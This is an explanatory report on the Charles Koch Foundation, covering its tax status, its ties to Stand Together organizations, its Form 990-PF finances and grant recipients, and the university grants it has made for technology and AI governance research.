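# The Charles Koch Foundation: history, structure and grants for technology and innovation

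## The foundation, its founder and the organizations around it

The Charles Koch Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in Arlington, Virginia. The industrialist Charles Koch founded it in 1980 and chairs its board. It gives mostly to universities and to nonprofits that work on education and employment, and its grants cover subjects including criminal justice, free expression, foreign policy and technology. Koch has also founded or financed many other organizations, some of which lobby and campaign. People often confuse these organizations because several of them share names, officers and an office building.

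### What a private foundation is

Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts many kinds of organization from income tax and sorts them by paragraph. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, defined broadly enough to include schools and research institutes. Its donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange it must stay out of election campaigns. Donors to a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" group, get no charitable deduction, but the group may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, as long as elections are not its main activity.

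Charities are in turn either public charities, which usually have many donors, or private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family. Public charities may do a little lobbying, but a penalty tax on lobbying expenses effectively prevents private foundations from doing any. A private foundation may make a grant to a group that is not a charity, but must then supervise how the group uses the money, a duty the tax code calls "expenditure responsibility".

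A private foundation must also pay out a minimum amount each year. To calculate this minimum in its return for 2024, the Charles Koch Foundation (2025) starts with the average market value of the assets it does not use directly for charity, subtracts 1.5 percent for working cash, and takes 5 percent of the rest, which comes to 4.925 percent of the average. It then subtracts its tax, mainly the 1.39 percent tax on net investment income, and makes any small adjustments. Grants and running costs both count toward the minimum, and a foundation that pays out more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years.

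That return is a Form 990-PF, which private foundations must file publicly each year. A foundation lists its assets, its officers and their pay, its best-paid employees and contractors, and the recipient, amount and stated purpose of every grant. It also names its larger donors, whose names public charities and 501(c)(4) groups may leave out of their public copies. An officer answers yes-or-no questions about lobbying and elections and signs the return under penalty of perjury. These disclosures make the Charles Koch Foundation easier to follow from outside than most of the organizations around it.

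### From family charity to university funder

Charles Koch's money comes from Koch, Inc. (formerly Koch Industries), a privately held conglomerate in oil, gas, chemicals and paper that his father, Fred C. Koch, founded. Charles and his brother David bought out their two other brothers in 1983, and by 2012 the pair owned 84 percent of the company. One estimate put Charles Koch's fortune at $66 billion at the end of 2022. The company and the Charles Koch Foundation have sometimes given together, as in 2014, when they granted $25 million to the United Negro College Fund. Charles Koch himself is the foundation's benefactor, and the only one of its managers it reports as having given more than 2 percent of all the contributions it has received.

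The Fred C. and Mary R. Koch Foundation, a family charity that dates from 1953, supports arts, education and social services in Kansas. David Koch later ran his own foundation, which gave to medical research, the arts and public policy groups.

In a 1974 speech to libertarian thinkers and business leaders in Dallas, Charles Koch argued that the best answer to Americans' estrangement from free markets was to develop "a well-financed cadre of sound proponents of the free enterprise philosophy", rather than to take political action. He later helped to found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and in 1980 he set up the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. Its stated aim was to advance social progress and well-being by developing and spreading what it called "the Science of Liberty".

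The early grants went well beyond universities, the obvious place to train a cadre. Between 1986 and 1990, the Charles and David Koch foundations together gave $4.8 million to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market political group that the brothers had helped create and that later evolved into Americans for Prosperity.

In 2011 the Charitable Foundation announced that it had split into the Charles Koch Foundation and the Charles Koch Institute. SourceWatch's *Stand Together Fellowships*, an entry in a wiki critical of corporate influence, dates the institute's creation to that September. Some accounts also say the foundation was founded in 2011, which is not quite right, because only the institute was a new corporation. The foundation kept its old tax number, 48-0918408, and took a shorter name.

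After the split, the institute ran internships and professional training, while the foundation concentrated on grants to higher education. By 2014 the foundation had given to almost 300 colleges and universities. UnKoch My Campus, a student campaign backed by Greenpeace and a teachers' union, charged that the foundation had obtained final approval over the hiring of economics professors at Florida State University in return for a donation. The foundation now tells applicants in its FAQ that "faculty call the shots" and that each grant follows the school's own procedures on hiring and curriculum. It also says that it posts its major multi-year university agreements online, which readers can use to test those two assurances.

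The Charles Koch Foundation's current purpose is wider and vaguer than the Science of Liberty. In *About Us*, the foundation says it invests in "social entrepreneurs" who can transform lifelong learning, post-secondary education and business.

### The organizations around it

In May 2019 the Kochs announced that their network would operate under the name Stand Together. The name covers both a loose community and several corporations. The central corporation, the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, is a 501(c)(6) business league rather than a charity, so it may lobby freely and do some electoral work, much as a 501(c)(4) may. It began in 2011 as the Association for American Innovation, according to KochDocs' *2018 Seminar Network Chamber of Commerce IRS Form 990* (2020), a page in an online archive of papers on the Koch groups. It soon became Freedom Partners, and in 2018 the Seminar Network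 Chamber of Commerce. (The "seminars" are the gatherings of wealthy donors that the Kochs have held since 2003.) For 2023 the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce (2024) reported 551 employees and $160.6 million in grants.

Brian Hooks's job titles suggest that "Stand Together" and the Chamber are much the same thing. The foundation describes him as its president and as chairman and chief executive of Stand Together. Siviq's *Brian Hooks*, a compilation from tax returns, lists his paid post for 2024 as chairman and chief executive of the Freedom Partners Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber's former name.

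The Charles Koch Institute became Stand Together Fellowships (sometimes written "Fellowship"), although some reference works say it became Stand Together Trust. An organization keeps its tax number when it changes its name. Stand Together Fellowships' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021 gives the number 27-4967732, with Charles Koch Institute as the legal name and Stand Together Fellowships as the trading name. The Trust is a different corporation, dating from 2013, with the legal name The Seminar Network, Inc. and the number 46-3508366. In its return for 2024, Stand Together Trust (2025) lists the Fellowships, under the institute's number, as a separate organization.

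The confusion arose because the institute's grantmaking was separated from its corporation. The institute gave away $47.8 million in 2021, and according to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organizations, that work moved to the Trust in 2022. Cause IQ, a directory of nonprofits, lists the Trust's web address under the institute's tax number. The Trust's own corporation was previously Concerned Veterans for America, according to KochDocs' *The Seminar Network, Inc*. The Stand Together Foundation, another charity with its own tax number, had expenses of $62.4 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Foundation*.

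Americans for Prosperity, the political arm, is a 501(c)(4) that organizes volunteers and lobbies for free-market policies. SourceWatch's *Americans for Prosperity* also lists two companion organizations: a charity, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates).

The Mercatus Center and the Institute for Humane Studies are the academic organizations around the foundation. Mercatus, at George Mason University in Virginia, produces market-oriented policy research, and Hooks ran it before he came to the foundation. The Institute for Humane Studies supports students and scholars in the classical liberal tradition, and Charles Koch has paid for a summer fellowship there since 1992. Neither is on the Trust's list of related organizations. Their ties to the other organizations are funding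 and board seats. The Trust gave the Institute for Humane Studies $2.68 million in 2024, and Siviq lists Hooks on both boards that year.

| Organization | Tax class | Lobbying | Election work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Koch Foundation | 501(c)(3), private foundation | None | None |
| Stand Together Trust | 501(c)(3), public charity | Limited | None |
| Stand Together Fellowships (the former Charles Koch Institute) | 501(c)(3), public charity | Limited | None |
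| Mercatus Center | 501(c)(3), public charity | Limited | None |
| Institute for Humane Studies | 501(c)(3), public charity | Limited | None |
| Americans for Prosperity | 501(c)(4), social welfare group | Unlimited | Some |
| Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | 501(c)(6), business league | Unlimited | Some |

The table shows what the law permits, which may differ from what an organization does. In 2021, for example, the Fellowships answered yes to a question about whether it had either lobbied or chosen to be covered by a particular set of lobbying limits, so the answer does not establish that it lobbied.

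### Independent organizations or one network

The Charles Koch Foundation is a member of Stand Together, which it describes to applicants as "a group of independent organizations with a shared vision". The foundation says it does not lobby, engage in advocacy or support political candidates or causes.

Critics describe something closer to a single enterprise. SourceWatch calls the Chamber "Koch-controlled" and reports that it supplies most of Americans for Prosperity's money. KochDocs' *Charles Kochs Nonprofits 2021 IRS 990 Tax Filings* (2022) goes further and includes ownership trees for the whole group. Both sites are hostile, but the trees are based on the organizations' own filings, so anyone can check them.

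The filings are Schedule R forms, on which a nonprofit lists its related organizations and names the "direct controlling entity" of each. Control here usually means the power to choose or remove a majority of another body's directors, or having one's own people hold a majority of its board seats. In its return for 2024, the Trust entered "STFEL" as the direct controlling entity of the Charles Koch Foundation. The abbreviation almost certainly stands for Stand Together Fellowships, which would make the institute created in 2011 the parent of the foundation it came out of. That is hard to reconcile with "independent", at least in relation to the Fellowships. Some caution is warranted because KochDocs warns that some of the 2021 disclosures it used are inconsistent with one another.

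On paper, Americans for Prosperity belongs to a political group of organizations that is separate from the charitable one. *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2023), its Schedule R for 2022, lists the Chamber and several organizations the Chamber controls, but not the Charles Koch Foundation. One of those organizations, the Stand Together C4 Fund, gave Americans for Prosperity $36 million that year, which supports SourceWatch's account of where its money comes from. Two years later, the Trust did not list Americans for Prosperity or the Chamber among its own related organizations. The filings therefore support the foundation's claim of independence much more strongly for the political group than for the charitable one.

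The foundation's return lists three 501(c)(4) groups, Believe in People, Key Change and Movement Musick, as related through "common directors", so the line between the organizations does not separate charity from politics. The Trust describes all three groups as grantmakers.

The two families are closely connected. Henrich Heuer, who keeps the foundation's books, is treasurer of the Trust and of the Chamber, and he also signed the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Form 990* (2024) as treasurer. The foundation and the Trust are in suite 800 of 4201 Wilson Boulevard in Arlington, the Chamber is in suite 900 and Americans for Prosperity is in suite 1000. In 2024 the Trust paid the Chamber $1.3 million for administrative services. The organizations openly pool resources. Stand Together Trust advertises access to funding, to a network of chief executives and nonprofit leaders, and to a common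 "playbook".

A shared treasurer and address are weak evidence of common direction, since many unconnected nonprofits pay outside providers for administrative services. The common founder and overlapping boards are better evidence, because directors decide what a foundation is for. None of this proves that anyone at Americans for Prosperity has a say in which professor gets a grant. KochDocs and SourceWatch would need minutes or correspondence, rather than tax returns, to show that.

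## What the tax filings show about control, money and recipients

The Charles Koch Foundation's Form 990-PF (*Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*) is the best public evidence of who runs the foundation and where its money goes, but poor evidence of what the money is for. The 2024 return is dated November 17, 2025, after an extension. On the same timetable, the 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026, so newer figures may already be public. The returns for 2020, 2021 and 2022 show the trend.

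### The board and the officers

Seven people sat on the board at the end of 2024: Charles Koch (chair), Chase Koch (vice chair), Elizabeth Koch, Brian Hooks, Dale Gibbens, David Robertson and Derek Johnson. None of them drew pay, and the foundation reported that each worked one hour a week. Johnson joined in October 2024. The other six were already directors in 2020.

The form has no field for directors' outside jobs. The Charles Koch Foundation's website profiles only two of the seven directors, Charles Koch as chairman and chief executive of Koch Industries and Hooks as head of Stand Together. Any posts the other five may hold at either organization would need to be confirmed from other sources. Three Kochs and the head of Stand Together hold four of the seven seats, enough to win an ordinary vote. A tax return cannot show whether they vote together, but their majority is another reason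 to doubt the foundation's independence from Stand Together.

Two paid officers, executive director Ryan Stowers and chief operating officer Jonathan Franklin, ran the foundation day to day until Stowers left on September 8, 2024. The foundation reported paying Stowers $358,593 that year and gave no reason for his departure. It listed no successor, which left Franklin as the only paid officer. The website still named Stowers as executive director in January 2026.

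The staff has shrunk too, from 42 employees earning more than $50,000 in 2020 to 27 in 2022 and 13 in 2024, not counting officers. The foundation had to disclose the titles of the five best paid of these employees. In 2024 they included a vice president for "Future Work" and a director of partnership development, and none of the five had technology in their title.

The pay figures also contain a small mistake. The foundation reported $579,873 as the total for officers and directors in 2024, but Stowers and Franklin together earned $674,822. It reported the same total for 2021, when it was correct, and for 2022, when it was not, so someone seems to have copied the number forward. The filings are signed under penalty of perjury, but they can still contain errors that nobody caught.

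The foundation does not say which directors it shares with the three related 501(c)(4) groups, Key Change, Movement Musick and Believe in People. The list of groups has changed over the years. In 2020 it consisted of CCKC4 and TSN Institute. Believe in People replaced TSN Institute in 2021, and Music C4 joined in 2022. Key Change and Movement Musick are probably CCKC4 and Music C4 under new names, but none of the four returns confirms this. (The vice chair's full name is Charles Chase Koch, which may account for the "CCK".)

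These shared directors matter because the three groups are allowed to lobby and the foundation is not. The foundation reported on the form that it had not given money, directly or indirectly, to any tax-exempt organization that is not a charity, and had not shared facilities or paid employees with one. Those answers also cover Americans for Prosperity and the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce. If they are right, the foundation was linked to the political groups in 2024 by people rather than grants.

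### Assets, gifts and the required payout

At the end of 2024 the foundation had assets worth $758.9 million, of which $754.5 million (99.4 percent) was in a single investment called Passive Fund III, whose address is a post office box in Wichita, Kansas. The 2020 return lists the same tax number under the name Non-Profit 1888 Feeder Fund LLC, into which the foundation put $504 million that year. A feeder fund collects money from investors and passes it on to a larger fund. In 2020 and 2021 the foundation also paid 1888 Management LLC, at the same post office box, for investment management. None of the returns lists the fund's holdings, so outsiders cannot tell which companies the foundation's wealth depends on.

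The foundation now receives almost no new gifts. It received $27.9 million in 2020, nearly all of it from the Charles G. Koch 1997 Trust, and $52.3 million in 2021. In 2022 it received $263,498, of which $200,000 came from Stand Together Trust. Its only donor in 2024 was the 1997 trust, which gave $44,958. The foundation now relies on its investments, which rose in value by $81.1 million in 2024, more than the foundation spent that year.

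| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at year end, market value ($ million) | 701.8 | 813.8 | 793.7 | 758.9 |
| Gifts received ($ million) | 27.9 | 52.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Grants paid ($ million) | 100.9 | 93.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Spending that counts toward the minimum ($ million) | 108.7 | 99.4 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| Required minimum ($ million) | 32.2 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 35.0 |

The table uses market values because the book values are misleading. The Charles Koch Foundation's book assets rose from $462.1 million to $813.8 million during 2021, but the foundation attributed $239.7 million of the increase to a new method of accounting for its investments.

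The foundation's minimum payout for 2024 is based on average assets of $715.7 million. Subtracting 1.5 percent for working cash leaves $705.0 million, and 5 percent of that is $35.2 million. The foundation then subtracted $342,277 of tax and added $98,643 that grantees had returned, which brought the requirement to $35.0 million. It counted $64.1 million of grants and $3.7 million of running costs toward this requirement, a total of $67.8 million in "qualifying distributions" on the form. That was 1.9 times the minimum, or about 9.5 percent of average assets.

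The foundation has exceeded the minimum payout by so much for so long that the rule hardly constrains it. In 2024 it let $112.3 million of excess payouts from 2019 expire unused and carried $249.0 million forward. With a requirement of about $35 million a year, it could have paid out nothing from 2025 to 2028 and stayed within the law. The directors can therefore choose the size of the grant budget, and they have been reducing it.

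Grants fell by more than a third between 2020 and 2024. Most of the drop came between 2021 and 2022, just as gifts to the foundation dried up, and the two declines are probably connected. In both 2020 and 2021, the foundation set aside part of its carried-forward excess to match the year's gifts to the dollar. Foundations can do this to give donors a larger tax deduction, provided they pay the gifts out. New gifts may therefore have funded much of the grantmaking in those two years.

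### Who received the money

Eleven recipients got at least $1 million each in 2024 grants and together received about 70 percent of the total. The table combines separate entries for the same institution and compares each institution's 2024 total with its total in the foundation's 2022 list.

| Recipient | 2024 ($ million) | Share of 2024 grants | 2022 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University Foundation | 23.7 | 37.0% | 2.3 |
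| Institute for Humane Studies | 6.1 | 9.5% | 5.9 |
| North Dakota State University and its foundation | 3.0 | 4.7% | 0.1 |
| Utah State University | 2.5 | 3.9% | 2.5 |
| SHRM Foundation | 1.9 | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| Education Design Lab | 1.8 | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| Jobs for the Future | 1.2 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| Ohio State University Foundation | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.4 |
| New York University | 1.1 | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Dartmouth College | 1.1 | 1.7% | 0.8 |
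| University of Texas at Austin | 1.0 | 1.6% | 0.05 |

The George Mason University Foundation, which raises money for the university, is by far the largest recipient overall, but a ranking from any one year can mislead. It received $14.9 million for general operating support in 2021 and only $2.3 million in 2022, when the Institute for Humane Studies ranked first and New York University second.

The big George Mason grant also hides a decline in the foundation's other grants, which fell by one third, from $60.5 million in 2022 to $40.4 million in 2024. In 2020 and 2021 the foundation also paid dozens of people directly, many of them exactly $3,510 each, under the heading "Educational Programs", but payments to individuals had ended by 2024.

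Some of the larger recipients outside the universities work on jobs and training. The SHRM Foundation is the charitable arm of an association of human resources managers, Jobs for the Future and Education Design Lab work on careers and new kinds of credentials, and Per Scholas trains people for jobs in information technology. Together, the four groups received $5.8 million in 2024. These grants fit the foundation's stated interest in education and business, as well as the job titles of the remaining staff.

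The foundation had promised little money beyond 2024. At the end of that year, it listed $1.1 million in grants approved for later payment, including $825,000 for New York University. At the end of 2021, it had listed $5.5 million, all for the Institute for Humane Studies.

### Trying to measure technology spending

The 2024 grant list gives "General operating support" as the purpose for all 93 entries. Taken literally, this would mean that the foundation let every recipient spend the money on any part of its work.

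It is very unlikely that every grant on the list was for general operating support. In the same return, the Charles Koch Foundation tells applicants to name the "specific project" they want supported, and says that it generally does not cover universities' overhead, a common use of general operating support. The main list also describes a $49,043 grant to a university in London as "General operating support", while a schedule of grants that need extra supervision describes the same grant as "programming support". The label looks like a default applied to the whole list.

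The foundation's statement of what it funds doesn't show whether it supports technology either. It mentions poverty, immigration, criminal justice reform, free expression and "other critical issues", but not technology or AI. This omission is weak evidence that the foundation ignores technology, because the wording has hardly changed since 2020 (the misspelling "pursing" appears in all four returns) and also leaves out foreign policy, which the foundation supports.

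One could instead make a rough estimate by adding up the grants to recipients known for work on technology. New York University, which has a center that studies technology policy, received $1,138,154 in 2024. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research center, received $500,000. Together they received $1.64 million, or 2.6 percent of all grants.

The figure could easily be too high, because New York University is a large institution and its entry does not tie the money to one center. The foundation gave it $3.7 million in 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022, and the change since then could reflect less work on technology or on something else. The Center for Growth and Opportunity is a better candidate, but its entry does not limit the $500,000 to technology either.

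The estimate could just as easily be much too low, mainly because of George Mason. If 7 percent of the George Mason University Foundation's $23.7 million went to technology research, the estimate would double. If all of it did, the three recipients alone would account for 40 percent of the Charles Koch Foundation's grants. A figure of 40 percent is implausible, but nothing in the return rules out either that or zero.

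The choice of which recipients to count is also arbitrary. Whether to include Per Scholas depends on whether teaching people to work in information technology is "technology" spending, and including it would add $903,000, more than half the original estimate. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which manages charitable projects for other donors, received $500,000 for one or more projects that the foundation does not name. Some money does not appear in the grant list at all. In 2024 the foundation wrote off two investments of $500,000 each, in AspireAbility, Inc. and Future State Venture Network LLC, without explaining what either was for.

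Earlier returns add little because the lists for 2020, 2021 and 2022 use only two labels, "General operating support" and "Educational Programs", and neither identifies a subject. Searching recipients' names for "tech" or "technology" does not help much either. Apart from universities such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the 2021 list has $23,038 for TechFreedom, $6,000 for Make Safe Tech, $5,754 for the Institute for Security and Technology and $3,600 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. These four grants add up to about 0.04 percent of that year's total. This estimate is even worse than the one for 2024 because it leaves out every university.

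The schedules of specially supervised grants are slightly more informative. They cover foreign universities and other recipients for which the foundation must obtain spending reports, and they give purposes such as "research support" and "travel". The clearest technology funding in any of the four returns is in the 2020 schedule, which lists four grants to the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, made between May 2018 and December 2019 and totaling $755,000. The stated purpose is "general operating support" for three of them and "program support" for the fourth, so only the recipient's name shows that they concern technology. Most of the foundation's money goes to American universities and public charities, which do not need this supervision and so do not appear in the schedules. Readers who want to know what a university grant was for must consult the foundation's announcements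 or the grant agreement.

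## Technology in the foundation's own statements and university grants

The Charles Koch Foundation's announcements and published agreements provide some of the information missing from its tax returns. From roughly 2017 to 2020, the foundation treated technology as a separate subject and paid universities to study its law, economics and politics. It no longer lists technology among its main subjects, though traces of the old list remain on its website.

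### How the foundation has described technology

The foundation once issued a separate call for proposals on technology. Its text survives in Thompson Grants' *Technology and Innovation Grants*, an undated listing for grant seekers. The foundation wanted research on barriers to innovation, on the "legal and regulatory frameworks most conducive to innovation", and on the role of innovation in society, including its connection to entrepreneurship and job creation. In that wording, innovation is the goal, and law either helps or hinders it. A scholar studying the harms of a new technology could have applied, but would have found it harder to fit the project to the call.

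The call probably dates from the late 2010s. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Newsroom* has eight items under "Technology & Innovation", dated from October 2017 to September 2020. Big Think's undated profile, *Charles Koch Foundation*, lists technology and innovation among the foundation's main areas of funding, along with criminal justice, free expression, foreign policy and economic opportunity.

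However, the filter is a poor guide to the grants. All eight items are labeled with other headings: four with Future of Work, three with Free Speech & Peace and one with Health Care. The filter also omits the announcements of four technology centers that the foundation helped to start, at the universities of Florida and Nebraska, New York University and UCLA. Technology looks more like a secondary tag than a program with its own staff and budget.

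In 2026 the Charles Koch Foundation's website menu lists eight focus areas: criminal justice, economic progress, the future of work, foreign policy, free speech and peace, health care, immigration, and liberalism. Technology is not among them, nor is it in the "about" page's statement of purpose, which concerns education, work and business. However, the foundation's FAQ includes "technology and innovation" in a list of the challenges its scholars work on.

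The FAQ is probably out of date, most likely because the Charles Koch Foundation rewrote *Who We Support* without updating the FAQ. The foundation announced new giving standards on August 30, 2022, and *Who We Support* appears to contain them. That page has "Partners call the shots" in place of the FAQ's "Faculty call the shots", and it omits the FAQ's sentence mentioning technology. The FAQ's list of subjects is also nearly identical to the one in the Big Think profile.

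Other recent evidence also suggests that technology is no longer a separate grant area. Michigan Tech's guide for researchers seeking grants, *Rolling Submission Opportunities*, lists the foundation's current areas as "Future of Work" and "Liberalism", the second of which covers research and teaching on classical liberal ideas. The foundation has not ruled technology out. In its general call, *All Grants*, it welcomes any research that shares its goals, and a foreign policy call, preserved in GrantExec's *Grand Strategy Research Grants*, includes technology as one of several themes. But scholars of technology now have to show how their work fits the foundation's goals or listed themes.

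### The university grants

The foundation's giving standards exclude applied research and development. This helps explain why its technology money has gone mainly to lawyers, economists and political scientists, who study technology rather than build it.

Some of the earliest grants concerned online speech. *Statement from Brian Hooks, President, Charles Koch Foundation* (Hooks, 2018) announced that the foundation was joining seven other funders, including Facebook and the Hewlett and Knight foundations, to support independent research on technology's role in civic discourse. It gave no amount. It also listed related work with the Newseum Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates over free speech and press freedom.

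The Columbia commitment is the only one of these with a known amount. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported in *Knight Institute Receives $6.5M in Grants from Democracy Fund, First Look Media* that the foundation had pledged $3.25 million over five years to help endow its litigation program, which the Knight Foundation would match. The institute's cases then included a lawsuit over government censorship on social media. The pledge was unusual because the foundation tells applicants that it does not typically fund endowments, and because a lawsuit is a more direct way to change policy than a research paper.

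In 2019 and 2020 the foundation helped to start four university centers on technology:

| Center | Announced | Foundation's grant | Heading | Other early donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Initiative, University of Florida | June 2019 | Up to $6 million | Economic Progress | None named in the agreement |
| Center for Social Media and Politics, New York University | October 2019 | $5 million | Free Speech & Peace | Knight Foundation ($5 million) and others |
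| Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, UCLA | January 2020 | $4 million | Economic Progress | Three others (about $6.25 million) |
| Governance and Technology Center, University of Nebraska | September 2020 | $1.3 million | Economic Progress | Menard family ($3.5 million), Knight Foundation ($250,000) and others |

The four grants total $16.3 million. Spread over five years, that would be about $3.3 million a year, or roughly 3 percent of what the foundation gave in 2020. Three of the four announcements are in the Economic Progress list of the Charles Koch Foundation's *Newsroom*, mixed in with items on occupational licensing and skilled trades.

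The University of Florida's Digital Markets Initiative, based in a public utilities research center at the business school, studies the business and regulatory side of growing digital markets. In its *DMI Annual Report 2022* (2022), director Mark Jamison thanked the foundation for "generous initial funding" and named AT&T, Apple and Facebook as sponsors. All three companies have a large stake in how governments regulate digital markets, so any concern about donors' influence on the initiative applies to them as well as to the foundation.

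The New York center studies how political information and misinformation spread on social media. It grew out of an existing lab, which had found that few Americans shared links to "fake news" sites on Facebook during the 2016 election campaign, and that people over 65 were disproportionately likely to do so. The center's *NYU Launches Center for Social Media and Politics* (2019) describes the grant as a $5 million matching grant, while the Charles Koch Foundation's *New York University Launches New Center to Study How Information Flows Online* (2019) gives no figure. The label "general operating support" seems accurate here, since the center's *Funding* page uses the same phrase for the foundation's grant and adds that such grants come with no promised products and that no funder may block publication.

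The foundation paid New York University $6.7 million in 2021 and 2022, more than the entire $5 million grant for the center. Either the university had other grants from the foundation or the foundation later added to this one, but the tax returns do not show which.

Magilton (2020) wrote in *University launches innovative center to study how technology is governed* that preliminary planning for the University of Nebraska center began in the spring of 2020 with the foundation's $1.3 million gift, months before a larger gift from the Menard family, who own a chain of home improvement stores. The center brings together law, business, engineering and journalism, and its first projects included a podcast and work on rural internet access and farm technology. According to the Charles Koch Foundation's *New center at University of Nebraska will explore the changing relationship* (2020), the two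 gifts would also pay for new professorships and visiting scholars.

The newest item under the Charles Koch Foundation's technology filter, *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible*, announced a grant for a smaller project. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School would use it to study intermediary liability, meaning laws that hold internet companies responsible for what their users do. Keller was concerned that rules for platforms also restrict the rights of ordinary users.

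A broader definition of technology would include more grants. The foundation has also supported an institute for "global innovation and growth" at North Dakota State University, a center for innovation and entrepreneurship at Santa Clara University, and a center at the University of Pittsburgh that studies technology alongside markets and government. "Innovation" in such names may mean little more than new businesses, which is one reason to leave these grants out of the total.

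### Grants that name artificial intelligence

The clearest case of the foundation funding AI research is at Arizona State University. The university's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* records $460,000 from the foundation for a project that ran from September 2019 to June 2022. Its *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2* records another $430,000 for January 2023 to August 2024, bringing the total to $890,000.

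"Soft law" means principles, guidelines, private standards and similar programs that create real expectations but governments cannot directly enforce. Arizona State's researchers held a workshop on soft law in Washington in January 2020 for 30 people from universities, companies and nonprofits. The Center for Law, Science and Innovation's *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law* acknowledged that the foundation paid for it. A foundation grant also supported the project behind a special issue of a law journal, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021).

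The same center built a database of 634 soft law programs for AI, published between 2001 and 2019. Its researchers Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant described the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90 percent of the programs dated from 2017 or later. Governments had created 36 percent of them, so soft law included more than industry self-regulation. The article does not mention the foundation, but the center, the subject and the period covered by the first grant match, so the foundation very probably helped to pay for the database.

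Soft law fits the interests of a donor that had asked which legal frameworks best suit innovation. Gutierrez and Marchant argued that soft law adapts faster than legislation and can complement or replace it. They also called the lack of enforcement its main weakness, and found that only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That result would be unwelcome to anyone who wants soft law to replace regulation, which is modest evidence that the donor did not dictate the findings.

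UCLA's institute is the other clear case. The Charles Koch Foundation's *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars to Study How to Harness* (2020) listed artificial intelligence first among the technologies whose effects the institute would examine, followed by robotics and digital free speech. UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020) also mentions autonomous vehicles and new digital media. It is unknown how much of the $4 million went to work on AI.

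The foundation's more recent grants on the future of work involve using AI rather than studying it. In its review of its partners' work in 2025, the Charles Koch Foundation (2025) called technology "a tool to unlock — not to replace — human ingenuity" and acknowledged that Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs. Its example was Per Scholas, a job training group that uses AI software from AdeptID to search thousands of former students' resumes for candidates who fit an employer's openings. The review also covers a project to prepare Texans for data center jobs and an index of companies that hire people without degrees, but no research on AI.

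### What a grant agreement allows

The whole contract for the Florida grant is public, so readers can check the foundation's assurances about academic freedom against its terms. In the Charles Koch Foundation's *Gift Agreement* (2019), both sides agree that the academic freedom of the university, its faculty and its students is "critical to the success" of the initiative. The university selects professors and fellows by its normal procedures, and the foundation has no vote, no seat on a committee and no right to review candidates. The university may not spend the money on influencing legislation or elections.

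The foundation's power comes from its control over the payments. The grant is for at most $6 million, divided into five yearly amounts of between $1.07 million and $1.38 million. After the first payment, the university's fundraising arm must submit a new request each June. If the foundation does not approve the request, it "is under no obligation to contribute any funds", and the agreement does not require it to give a reason.

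The foundation can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice for any of three reasons: the university has broken its terms, the law requires it, or the programs "are not advancing the Initiative's Mission". The university must then return any unspent money. The agreement does not specify who judges whether the mission is advancing. The mission, to "examine the business and regulatory implications of growing digital markets", favors no particular conclusion, so the foundation would find it hard to justify ending the agreement over an unwelcome paper and could much more easily decline the next June request.

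These terms matter more because almost two thirds of the money, up to $3.9 million, was for the salaries and benefits of two tenure-track professors. Such posts can last for decades, so a university that lost the gift in its second year could be left paying the salaries, a risk that a dean would notice without any threat from the foundation.

Jamison, the director, must approve everyone who joins the initiative, in line with the university's procedures. The foundation has no such say over hiring. The university had already chosen Jamison to lead the research center when the foundation agreed to fund his proposal, so the foundation knew his plans before it signed.

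In margin comments on its template *Grant Agreement* (2021), the Charles Koch Foundation explains why it wants such terms. It says faculty have told it that being able to approve colleagues helps them get the people they need. Yearly approval is supposed to let professors change course and to "ensure donor intent" by allowing the foundation to reconsider if a project's focus changes substantially. These two purposes conflict, because the foundation can stop paying when a professor changes direction.

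### The dispute over academic influence

UnKoch My Campus, a student campaign, argues that gifts like these buy influence. In its May 2021 report, *Increased Funding, Increased Influence*, it counted more than $458 million in grants overseen by Charles Koch since 2005 to over 550 universities and related nonprofits. The yearly total rose from $10.5 million in 2009 to $112 million in 2019. About 40 percent of the money since 2005 went to George Mason University, the Mercatus Center and the Institute for Humane Studies. The campaign says the aim is to produce "intellectual fodder" for Koch's political groups and to recruit students into them.

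UnKoch My Campus has also applied the charge to technology. Its petition against the $4 million gift to the technology institute, *Protect UCLA from the Koch Network!*, accuses the foundation of a history of buying influence over hiring, curriculum and research. The petition does not identify any decision at the institute that the foundation influenced. The campaign's totals likewise measure only how much Koch gave, not what he got for it.

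The historical part of the charge is better supported, partly by the Charles Koch Foundation itself. In *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018), John Hardin, the foundation's director of university relations, wrote that agreements with George Mason from 2006 to 2009 had given the foundation "a say in recommending candidates" for the posts it funded. The university's faculty could still reject them, and sometimes did. A 2008 agreement with Florida State University had let a donor representative review candidates, but Hardin said the foundation never used this option. He said the foundation had since removed such clauses, and that many universities still offered donors similar input.

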